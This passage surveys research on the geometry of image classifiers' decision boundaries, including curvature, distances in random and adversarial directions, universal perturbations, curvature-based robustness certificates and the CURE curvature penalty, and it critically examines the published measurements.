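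Finite differences apply the same idea to a network. Instead of computing the Hessian, one compares the gradient at two points a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ [∇F(x + hz) − ∇F(x)] / h.

The value of h sets the scale of the measurement, so different values may give different results. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with ELU units, which replace the flat half of a ReLU with a smooth curve. This had little effect on accuracy, but their measurements apply to ELU networks, not ReLU networks.

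### Curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measure the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the image. This Hessian differs from that of F even when there are only two classes. The usual loss is then ℓ = log(1 + e^F). If p is the probability that the network gives to the rival class, the Hessian of the loss is

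pH + p(1 − p) ∇F∇Fᵀ.

The first term comes from the bending of F, and the second comes from the loss function and acts only along the gradient. For a linear classifier, H is zero and the boundary is flat, but the second term remains. If the gradient has length 10, the loss curvature at the boundary is ¼ × 100 = 25. Multiplying all the logits by ten would raise it to 2,500 without moving the boundary.

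We can still recover the boundary's curvature from the loss. Projecting onto the tangent space removes the second term, and dividing by the length of the loss gradient, p‖∇F‖, cancels p. With more than two classes, the loss also depends on the other logits, and this exact relationship no longer holds.

### The distance to the boundary in random directions

A curved boundary is not necessarily closer to an image than a flat one, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that only the distance to the boundary determines how easy an image is to attack. For a given shortest distance, though, curvature affects how far away the boundary is in other directions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how far one has to move an image to reach the boundary when only some randomly chosen directions are available.

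Suppose an attacker may change an image only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, but can choose the best direction inside it. If F is linear, only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace matters. On average, a random subspace contains a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the available slope falls by a factor of about √(m/d). The distance to the boundary is therefore about

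√(d/m) × margin.

For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, noise in a single random direction typically has to be about 55 times the margin to reach the boundary. An attacker who can combine fifty random directions needs only about 8 times the margin. A little freedom to choose the direction therefore makes noise much more dangerous, even if the noise remains mostly random.

The theorem gives lower and upper limits that hold with high probability. For a linear classifier with two classes, the limits that hold with 90% probability are about 6 and 11 margins for fifty dimensions. They are much further apart for a single random direction, at about 17 and 1,800 margins, because that direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

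For a curved boundary, the theorem needs the curvature to be small. After moving t sideways, the boundary has departed from its tangent by about κt²/2, where κ is the curvature. The search takes place at a distance of about √(d/m) margins, so this departure is small compared with the margin only if

κ × margin is much less than 2m/d.

Fawzi and colleagues state a condition of the same form with a smaller constant. For a 90% guarantee with fifty dimensions, the radius of curvature must be at least about 645 margins. For a single direction, it must be at least about 67 million margins, so the boundary must be practically flat.

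Their definition of curvature is also stricter than the largest principal curvature. At each point on the boundary between the two classes, they find the largest ball that fits on each side and touches the boundary there. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. Two flat, parallel walls a distance w apart have principal curvatures of zero, but no ball between them can have a radius above w/2, so the curvature by this definition is 2/w. At a sharp crease, no ball fits on one of the sides, so the curvature is infinite. The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks.

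The predictions are nonetheless accurate. Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio of actual to predicted distance for 1,000 images per network, using a new random subspace for each image. When m was a hundredth of d, the predicted distance was ten margins, and the average ratio was 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 for VGG-19, a larger network, on ImageNet. They also built a non-random subspace from scattered copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these words too faint to see changed the label of a photograph.

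Fawzi and colleagues infer from the close match that the boundaries have little curvature. That is plausible for most directions, and cross-sections through random directions also looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. But the match does not show that the strict condition holds, because a boundary could bend sharply in only a few directions, and a small random subspace would barely overlap with them.

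### One perturbation for most images

The 2017 paper on universal perturbations proves that if the decision boundary bends sharply along the same directions for many images, a single fixed change can alter the label of most images.

Measure distances in margins, so that the nearest boundary point is 1 away. Suppose that, in the plane containing the direction to that point and some direction v at right angles to it, the image's region fits inside a circle that touches the boundary at the nearest point. If the circle's radius is R, an image moving along v leaves it after a distance of

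√(2R − 1).

An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary. Let v be a direction perpendicular to the shortest path to that point. If the boundary curves toward the image along v as an arc of a circle with a radius of 5 margins, moving along v reaches the boundary after 3 margins. With a radius of 50 margins, it takes about 10. If the boundary were flat, moving along v would never reach it. If the same perturbation along v changes the predicted class of most images, it is a universal perturbation.

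The theorem replaces this single direction with an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary bends toward the image along most directions, for almost every image. A random vector in the subspace then crosses the boundary for most images. Averaged over all vectors of a suitable length, the share of images that change label is at least 1 − δ − β, where β is the share of directions in which the bending fails and δ is an error rate one can choose. At least one vector must do as well as the average, so a universal perturbation exists. Its length is at most

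(1/κ) √(2 log(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ.

The second term is the distance needed to leave the circle. The first term accounts for vectors that point slightly away from an image's nearest boundary point, and it shrinks as m grows because random vectors in a large subspace are nearly at right angles to any given direction. The quadratic model behind the theorem omits the usual factor of ½, so κ is half the curvature of the circle. For circles with a radius of 5 margins, κ is 0.1. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.6 margins, a tenth of the distance needed in a typical random direction on CIFAR-10.

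The assumptions are strong. For almost every image, a quadratic surface must enclose the region with the image's label out to the full length of the perturbation. The second derivatives must also be large enough in the whole plane, including along the normal, so this condition involves more than the boundary's principal curvatures. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that every image has the same margin. One inequality in the printed definition is reversed, but the proof uses the correct version.

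Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved a theorem for locally flat boundaries. If the shortest perturbations for different images lie mostly in a shared m-dimensional subspace, then some vector with length on the order of √m times the margin changes the label of most images, provided that one can choose for each image whether to add or subtract it. This choice matters because, with two equally large classes, adding a fixed vector pushes only one of them over a flat boundary. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. In deep networks, the shortest perturbations span more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too loose to explain the very small universal perturbations that attackers find.

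To test the curved model, they averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images, using a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, and kept the directions with the largest positive eigenvalues. Random combinations of a few of these directions changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of validation images. The perturbations were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. A purpose-built algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace based on the flat model, built from the shortest perturbations, changed fewer labels.

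This is good evidence that the shared curved directions matter, since the theorem predicted that random vectors would work. The evidence for the theorem's assumption is weaker. Curvature was positive on average over the subspace for images not used to find it, but the theorem needs a minimum value in most individual directions. Curved directions may also overlap with directions that lead straight to the boundary. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, a subspace of 200 shared curved directions contained 64% of the length of LeNet's adversarial perturbations, compared with 25% for random noise. Some of the success may therefore come from slope, although the poorer results with the shortest perturbations suggest that slope doesn't explain all of it.

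*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) restates the argument in terms of a bounding circular arc and agrees that the bounds are largely common to different images. Training on universal perturbations helps little because two random vectors from the subspace are nearly at right angles, so a network that learns to resist one remains vulnerable to many others. Different networks share some of these directions, which may help a universal perturbation fool several of them.

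### The quadratic bound on the loss

The 2018 paper on curvature regularisation asks how curvature affects the shortest perturbation for a single image. It considers two classes and assumes that the network misclassifies an image once its loss exceeds a threshold, which is log 2 for the usual loss. Let c be the gap between the threshold and the current loss, g the gradient of the loss, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, with ν positive. If the loss is exactly quadratic near the image, a change of length α raises it by at most

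‖g‖α + ½να².

A change that reaches the threshold must make this at least c. Solving for α gives

α ≥ (‖g‖/ν) [ √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ].

The upper bound comes from moving a distance α along u, the eigenvector that belongs to ν. This raises the loss by |g·u|α + ½να², so replacing ‖g‖ with |g·u| in the lower bound gives a distance at which the label has certainly changed. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u.

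If the gradient has length 1 and points along u, and the loss gap c is 0.5, the distance is 0.5 when the curvature ν is zero, 0.23 when it is 10, and 0.09 when it is 100. At high curvature the distance is roughly √(2c/ν), so the curvature has to fall about fourfold for the distance to double. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and u for an ordinary network. With that cosine and a curvature of 10, the distance is between 0.23 and 0.28, so the bounds are fairly tight even when the gradient is not fully aligned with u.

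This result is compatible with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Their argument concerns a linear score whose slope is steep in many dimensions, while the quadratic bound compares losses with the same slope and gap. Among those losses, one that bends upward reaches the threshold sooner than a linear one.

We can infer little from the bound about the boundary's own curvature. When the gradient points along u, the relevant bending is that of the loss, perpendicular to its level surfaces. Near the boundary, P removes this direction from the curvature formula, so a network can have a flat boundary and a sharply curved loss.

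Assuming a quadratic loss is also unsafe for confident networks. For example, a linear classifier with F = −2 at an image and a slope of 1 has a margin of 2, and the formula gives 2.3. Multiplying the logits by five leaves the margin at 2, but the formula now gives about 35. The loss is almost flat near the image and rises steeply close to the boundary, so the derivatives at the image don't capture the rise. The lower bound therefore holds only for the quadratic approximation. It gives a reason to penalise loss curvature during training, but experiments have to show whether the penalty makes a network more robust.

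### Certificates from a curvature bound

A certificate is a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. To obtain one from second derivatives, one needs a limit that holds everywhere an attacker could go. Suppose no second derivative of F exceeds M in size, in any direction, at any point in the region. Then a change of length α raises F by at most ‖∇F‖α + ½Mα², and the label can't change until this reaches |F(x)|. The image is therefore safe up to

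(‖∇F‖/M) [ √(1 + 2M|F(x)|/‖∇F‖²) − 1 ].

The algebra is the same as for the quadratic bound, but this result needs no approximation because M bounds the curvature over the whole region. With a logit gap of 4, a slope of 8 and M = 6, the certified distance is 0.43.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues of H to compute l2 certificates by convex optimisation. Finding the nearest point with F = 0 is normally a hard problem with many local minima. The paper instead minimises, over all y, half the squared distance from the image to y plus a multiple of F(y). F is zero on the boundary, so the minimum is a lower bound on half the squared margin. If the multiple is small enough compared with the eigenvalue bounds, the sum is convex and a computer can find its minimum reliably.

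The same information can also prove that an attack exists. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) analyses both kinds of guarantee. Moving a distance α along the gradient raises F by at least ‖∇F‖α − ½Mα². With the same gap and slope and M = 6, this lower bound reaches the gap of 4 at α = 0.67, so the margin must lie between 0.43 and 0.67. With M = 10, the bound never reaches 4, so it can't guarantee that an attack exists.

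Both methods need differentiable networks, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at each crease, where no finite M bounds the second derivative. They also need a reasonably tight bound on the second derivatives. Entesari and colleagues compute their bound layer by layer. If one layer has slope at most L and second derivative at most M, and the next has slope at most a and second derivative at most b, the second derivative of the composition of the two layers is at most bL² + aM. If every layer has a slope bound of 2 and a second-derivative bound of 1, the combined bound is 1 after one layer, 6 after two, 28 after three and more than 500,000 after ten. With that last bound, the certified distance for a gap of 4 and a slope of 8 is only 0.004, even if the true margin is much larger.

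According to *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, deep networks trained without a curvature penalty can have large curvature bounds and therefore small certificates. When networks were trained with the penalty, the paper's certificates were considerably larger than those of CROWN, an earlier method that bounds slopes instead of curvature.

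## Measurements of the boundary around real images

The theorems on curvature assume that the boundary bends by no more than a certain amount or bends in the same directions for many images. Only measurements can show whether trained networks meet these conditions. Early studies examined one boundary point or one line between images at a time. More recent studies examine many directions around the same image or estimate the total size of the boundary.

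### Connected regions

A network could give the label "puma" to one large region of image space or to thousands of small pockets. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), the published version of *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths between images with the same label. Their algorithm starts with a straight line. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves its midpoint back inside by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats the process on each half. It accepts a path once every sampled point has the right label, with samples spaced at one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images.

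The main test used CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. In the first kind, both images were photographs. In the other two, the second image was either a photograph of something else or pure noise, altered so that CaffeNet gave it the same label as the first image. The algorithm found a path for every pair. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. If a path that much longer had a single bend in the middle, the bend would be off the straight line by 0.7% of the distance between the images.

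Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't prove that a path never leaves the region. Where the line enters another class, a tiny adversarial change is enough to restore the label, so the paths with short detours may exist because the network is easy to fool. The regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually fell outside.

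### Flat in most directions

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones dominated, so on average the boundary bent away from the image. This doesn't conflict with the theorem on universal perturbations, which requires the boundary to bend toward the image in some shared directions, not in all directions.

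The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the image is on, so it flips when an attack moves the image just across. Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect adversarial examples. Using the sign of the average curvature, they correctly identified at least 93% of both the original and the altered CIFAR-10 images. (The table in the 2017 version gives the opposite signs from its text, probably by mistake.) On ImageNet, the method was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet with the best threshold. It recovered the original label of 92% of the altered images for GoogLeNet and 74% for VGG-19. The attack was DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, and detection became less accurate when the perturbations were several times larger.

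LeNet tolerated noise outside the subspace of 200 shared curved directions much better than noise inside it. The difference between two random images had only about 10% of its length in this subspace, a much smaller share than for random noise or adversarial perturbations. Moving from one image to another therefore involves little movement along the sensitive directions, which helps explain why straight lines between images usually stay within a region. The network's sensitivity to directions in which images differ little also resembles tilting. This is only modest evidence for tilting, though, because photographs vary mostly along a few directions, and almost any subspace that misses those would contain little of the difference between two images.

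### Random directions and exact boundary points

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured how far the boundary is from an image in random directions. For each CIFAR-10 image and adversarial example, they took 1,000 perpendicular directions, moved along each in small steps until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label. An attack that minimizes the change to an image leaves it so close to the boundary that a short step in most directions restores the original label.

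A defence called region classification exploits this closeness by taking a majority vote among random points in a small cube around the input. It corrected 71% of such adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 95% on MNIST. He and colleagues then designed an attack that has to fool the network at the altered image and at 19 points around it. Region classification correctly labelled only 5% of the resulting examples on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. The attack needed perturbations about 37% larger on CIFAR-10 and roughly twice as large on MNIST. Adversarial examples therefore exist well inside the wrong region, not only along its edge. The surroundings of these examples still differed from those of ordinary images, and a small network trained on the recorded distances and labels told the two apart with 90.4% accuracy. He and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could imitate ordinary surroundings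 more closely.

In random directions, adversarial training moved the boundary farther from CIFAR-10 images but closer to MNIST digits. The smallest successful attack, which measures the distance to the nearest part of the boundary, became larger on both datasets. On MNIST, it rose from 0.073 to 0.088 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1). A network can thus become more robust to attacks but less robust to random noise. Paiton and colleagues object that He and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range, which left no two of the MNIST directions exactly perpendicular and made the sample uneven.

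Attacks give only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) computed "flip points", which lie exactly on the boundary. For each image, they searched for the nearest point where the two class scores tie. No solver is guaranteed to find it, but different solvers almost always gave the same result. The network had 12 hidden layers with smooth activation functions and distinguished ships from planes. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, which summarise an image's patterns at different scales, rather than pixels.

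These points can be used to test the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, which divides the logit gap by the slope. The estimate was too small by a factor of about two for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some others, so the logit gap must have closed more slowly than the slope at the image predicts. The gradient's direction was more useful than its length. Moving along it until the label changed gave a distance that was on average only 1.06 times the distance to the nearest flip point, although for 7% of images the path left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. Searching for a crossing is therefore much more reliable than calculating one from the slope. An attack that maximises the loss within a fixed distance can also overestimate the distance to the boundary. For one image, it produced an adversarial example at a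 distance of 0.494, while the nearest flip point was only 0.178 away.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also give better evidence that regions are connected. The straight line between two correctly classified test images of ships stayed within the "ship" region for 89% of pairs, and chains of such lines through other ships connected all the remaining pairs, without adversarial detours. However, this evidence comes from one small network with 84% test accuracy.

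Straight lines between two flip points often left the boundary, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that it is far from linear. This is compatible with the flatness that Fawzi and colleagues found, because principal curvatures describe only a small neighbourhood of one point. A surface that is nearly flat around every point can still change direction considerably between two distant points.

### Fifty close directions around one image

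The nearest boundary point doesn't show whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many. Paiton and colleagues looked for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image x they searched for a perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖,

where L is the loss for the correct class and c sets the penalty on length. The first term favours changes that make the network more wrong, and the second favours short ones. The altered image had to be misclassified and to have valid pixel values. Once the search had found a perturbation, they repeated it with the further condition that the next one be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and stopped at fifty directions per image.

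The search is greedy because it never revises an earlier direction. It also isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation at any step, so every distance is an upper limit. The search found fifty directions for every image, but the computation stopped at fifty, so there may be more.

The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks after each image is moved a set l2 distance along its first or tenth direction. One network was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 0.5.

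| Distance | Natural, 1st direction | Natural, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

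The percentages look more precise than they are. They match the share of the 100 images that kept their label, multiplied by the network's accuracy on the whole test set, so 1.91% stands for two images and 10.48% for eleven. Even so, for the naturally trained network, moving images a distance of 0.25 along the tenth direction clearly changed their labels almost as often as moving them along the first.

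A flat boundary could not produce these numbers unless the search had missed closer crossings. If ten mutually perpendicular perturbations, each no longer than 0.25, reach a flat boundary, their average also reaches it and has length at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.08. For the naturally trained network, the search found a crossing within 0.25 in the tenth direction for 89 images, but for 54 images it found no crossing within 0.1 even in the first. At least 43 images belong to both groups. If the boundary around these images were flat, and the earlier perturbations were no longer than the tenth, each image would have a crossing within about 0.08 that the search missed.

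The same argument applies if the boundary bends away from the image everywhere. The region beyond it is then convex, so the average of ten points in that region also lies in it. Either the boundary bends toward the image in some directions, or the perturbations lead into different classes. Both are plausible, since Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined, and an image can have several other classes nearby.

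### Between the directions

Paiton and colleagues tested whether the boundary is also close between the fifty directions. It would be far away there if the misclassified regions were narrow spikes pointing at the image. They started with subspaces spanned by the first few directions and moved to larger ones, up to all fifty. In each subspace they drew 100 random directions and located the boundary along each one by repeatedly halving an interval.

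If the boundary were flat, a random direction in a fifty-dimensional subspace would typically reach it at about seven (√50) times the shortest distance, and half the directions would point away from it. The measured distances grew much more slowly. They increased smoothly but less than proportionally as the subspace gained dimensions, mostly over the first few. For most images, the farthest boundary point in the sample was not much farther than the longest of the perturbations that define the subspace. For a minority, the boundary was much farther away between two close directions.

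Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions around natural images. This is evidence against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated, and against a later proposal that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed continuous regions of adversarial examples along a single line.

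The reported distances, however, include only boundary points with valid pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the naturally trained network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The farther away the boundary is in a given direction, the more likely the boundary point is to have invalid pixel values, so excluding these directions probably makes the boundary look closer than it is. The conclusion holds for the remaining directions, but it doesn't establish that the boundary is close throughout the subspace.

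The MNIST results also differ from the CIFAR-10 results more than the description "largely consistent" suggests. At a distance of 2, the accuracy of the naturally trained digit network was 1.77% along the first direction, 47.91% along the third and 93.55% along the tenth, so only a few perpendicular directions caused many errors at that distance. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than thirty directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding more to the black and white pixels of MNIST, which already lie at the limits of the valid range. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the naturally trained network, 90% of the sampled directions left that range before reaching the boundary. The finding of a large subspace of close directions therefore applies to CIFAR-10 more than to image classifiers in general.

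### Curvature in random and adversarial subspaces

For the curvature measurements, Paiton and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks with smooth ELU units, 50 of the images, and ten directions per image. They compared boundary points between an image and its adversarial examples with boundary points between two test images. The boundary curved more at the adversarial points. Near natural images, the naturally trained network's boundary had a negative average curvature. Fawzi and colleagues had found the same with different networks and a different way of computing second derivatives.

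At each adversarial boundary point, they also measured the boundary's curvature within two subspaces, one spanned by random directions and the other by the adversarial directions found for that image. The curvature was much larger in the adversarial subspace. A random direction along the boundary mixes all the principal directions, so its expected curvature is the average of the principal curvatures. If ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 1 and the others were zero, that average would be only about 0.003. Fawzi and colleagues' accurate predictions for random subspaces in 2016 are therefore compatible with sharp bends in the directions an attacker would use.

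### Training and architecture

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images. At a distance of 0.5 along the first direction, the naturally trained ResNet-50 misclassified all 100 images, while the adversarially trained one still classified 72 correctly. Paiton and colleagues write in their abstract that both distances and curvatures "reduce" after adversarial training, but their results show that distances increased. Curvature did fall, and it fell more near the images than on the boundary between pairs of test images. The difference between the two networks was large in adversarial subspaces and smaller in random ones.

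After adversarial training, the fifty directions also led to a wider mix of classes across the boundary for images from eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues interpret this mix as less closely related to meaning, since more of the neighbouring classes have little in common with the image. In a second architecture, WideResNet-70-16, the mix widened for only six classes.

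In other respects, the choice between these two architectures made little difference. With natural training, their distances to the boundary were almost the same and grew in the same way with the number of dimensions. With adversarial training, the distances were larger for the WideResNet, which is also the more robust of the two, but Paiton and colleagues note that the training settings differed and may explain more of this gap than the architecture does. The two networks had similar curvature profiles, though the WideResNet measurements covered only ten images and eight directions for each image. Both architectures are convolutional networks with residual connections, which pass a layer's input around it, so the comparison can't show whether a very different design, such as a transformer, would have the same boundary geometry.

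The study used only one training run for each CIFAR-10 network. Five runs on MNIST gave similar distances, with less variation between runs than between images, but this is indirect evidence about CIFAR-10. The study measured curvature only in ELU networks.

Paiton and colleagues report that vulnerability increases with boundary curvature, based largely on a comparison of two training methods. But adversarial training changed the boundary's distance from the images, its curvature and the neighbouring classes at the same time, so the measurements fit two explanations equally well. A flatter boundary may make a network harder to attack, or the boundary may become flatter as a side effect of moving away from the images.

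### The size of the boundary

Distances and curvatures describe the boundary at particular points. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead estimate how much boundary a region of image space contains. A boundary with many folds has a larger surface than a smooth one that separates the same images. The boundary's size is a length in two dimensions and an area in three. In higher dimensions Burfitt and colleagues call it a volume, although it is still the size of a surface.

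Measuring the surface directly is impractical, so they thicken it. Take all the points within a distance ε of the boundary, which form a tube around it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of the tube as

V(ε) = 2ε (A + ε²k/3 + …),

where A is the size of the surface and k depends on its curvature. The formula holds for a smooth surface if ε is small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself. For a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, A and k both equal 4π. With ε = 0.1, the curvature term adds only 0.3%, so dividing the tube's volume by 2ε gives almost exactly the area. For a fixed small ε, one can therefore compare the boundaries of two networks by comparing their tubes.

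Burfitt and colleagues estimate the tube's volume by the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an exact calculation with random sampling:

1. Choose a region of image space and draw 100,000 random points from it.
2. Attack each point with the fast gradient sign method, using a step of size ε.
3. Count the points whose label changes. Their share of the sample estimates the share of the region that the tube fills.

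The random error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With 100,000 points, its standard deviation is at most 0.0016. The attack may cause a more serious error by missing a crossing, so the result is a lower bound.

The attack measures distance in the l-infinity norm, while Weyl's formula uses l2. Burfitt and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the two distances to a random flat boundary differ by a nearly constant factor, which would not affect comparisons between networks. This argument is sound, but their theorem gives the wrong factor. It puts the average ratio of the l2 to the l-infinity distance at about 0.8, but this ratio can never be below 1. The correct value grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and is about 22 for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR-10. A tube with an l-infinity radius of 0.003 around an MNIST boundary is therefore less thin in l2, where its radius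 is about 0.067. In one region on MNIST, Burfitt and colleagues saw the tube's volume grow faster than ε, which they attribute to curvature, and they chose small values of ε to limit the effect.

They measured the boundary in boxes around the training images, where each pixel may change by up to 0.2 (0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10), and in similar boxes around points on the boundary itself. They located these points on straight lines between training images of different classes. They also tried the whole space of possible images but left out those results as too noisy.

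The experiments varied dropout in the last hidden layer from 0 to 50%, with ten networks at each setting, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, the boundary around the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the minimum was at about 30%, and accuracy peaked between 30% and 40%. On CIFAR-10, the minimum was at 20% to 30%, just before accuracy levelled off. The boundary between classes, however, generally grew with dropout, even while accuracy was improving.

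Results for fully connected networks were less regular. On MNIST, their accuracy was highest at about 10% dropout, close to the setting with the least boundary around the training images. As dropout increased, the boundary between classes shrank when training with stochastic gradient descent and grew when training with Adam. Burfitt and colleagues claim only that, across all three datasets, the best accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two measurements.

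The paper's abstract states that in convolutional networks boundary volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy. The results support the weaker claim that, near the training images, the most accurate networks tended to have the smallest boundary volume. The boundary between classes did not show this pattern. In most of the experiments, the networks with more dropout also trained for longer, so dropout may not be the only cause of the differences.

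These results concern accuracy more than robustness. Burfitt and colleagues did not compare boundary volume with robust accuracy, and the random points they sampled are not very close to the training images. Changing every MNIST pixel by a random amount of up to 0.2 moves an image by an l2 distance of about 3.2. Paiton and colleagues found that moving an image by a distance of 2 in the first direction was enough to fool a naturally trained digit network on almost every image. A network could therefore have little boundary in the box sampled around an image and still have some of it very close to the image.

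Boundary thickness, an older measure, is more closely connected with robustness. Burfitt and colleagues describe it as the average distance between level sets of the network's output for two classes, where a level set contains all the points with the same output. Earlier work found that thickness indicates adversarial robustness. If the logit difference F changes by 8 per unit of distance, the probability of one class rises from 25% to 75% over a distance of about 0.27, which is the thickness between those two levels. Making every logit ten times larger reduces the thickness to 0.027 without moving the boundary. Thickness thus depends on the network's confidence as well as the boundary's position, so comparisons between networks have to account for both.

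### Boundaries formed from a prompt

A language model can also act as a classifier, without any change to its weights, when its prompt contains labelled examples. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, mapped the boundaries of such classifiers on simple tasks with two classes. The boundaries were often irregular and not smooth, even when a straight line could separate the examples. These maps can't be compared directly with the measurements on image classifiers, because they show how irregular a boundary is on a small plane of numerical inputs, whereas the image measurements show how close it is to photographs in thousands of dimensions.

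## Training experiments that flatten the boundary

Robust networks tend to have flatter boundaries, but measurements alone can't show whether flatness makes them robust. To test this more directly, researchers add a curvature penalty to training, then attack the network to see whether its robust accuracy has risen. Most of these experiments penalise the curvature of the training loss rather than that of the boundary, because the loss is easy to compute at every image, while finding a boundary point takes a search.

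### The loss before and after adversarial training

In their 2018 paper on curvature regularisation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first examined how adversarial training changes a network. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and trained them further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from trained networks isolates the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run.

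They plotted the boundary in planes containing its normal and one random direction. After the extra training, the boundary was flatter and farther from the image. Such plots can mislead because the boundary's apparent shape depends on the plane chosen. Cross-sections reproduced by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show one network's boundary as nearly flat in one plane and sharply curved in another.

The eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, are the stronger evidence. Only a few were large in the original network, and these became much smaller after the extra training. The gradient also lined up more closely with the direction of greatest curvature, with the average cosine between them rising from 0.43 to 0.90.

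A flatter loss makes single-step attacks nearly as effective as multi-step ones. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, but only 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the image points towards the worst nearby change, so further steps add little. A large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks is therefore a sign that the loss is curved.

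### Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty called CURE to test whether the flatter loss explains the robustness. CURE lowers curvature without training on adversarial examples. The researchers started from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries. A difference between two gradients approximates Hz.

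Averaging over random directions would be slow, because most of them miss the few that matter. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero. For a random direction of length 1, ‖Hz‖ is typically about 1.8, but for a direction with a cosine of 0.43 to the curved one, it is 43. CURE therefore uses a single direction based on the gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image x, keep only the sign of each entry, and scale the result to length 1. This is z.
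2. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
3. Take the squared length of the difference, ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².
4. Multiply it by a constant, add it to the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

Training lasted 20 epochs and again started from trained networks. The distance h, which sets the scale on which the loss has to be flat, rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed there. On pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 1.5 changes each value by about 7/255, close to the 8/255 allowed in the attacks. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, where the same step would change each value by a small fraction of one 8-bit level, so the published h probably refers to rescaled images.

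The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255.

| Network and measure | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
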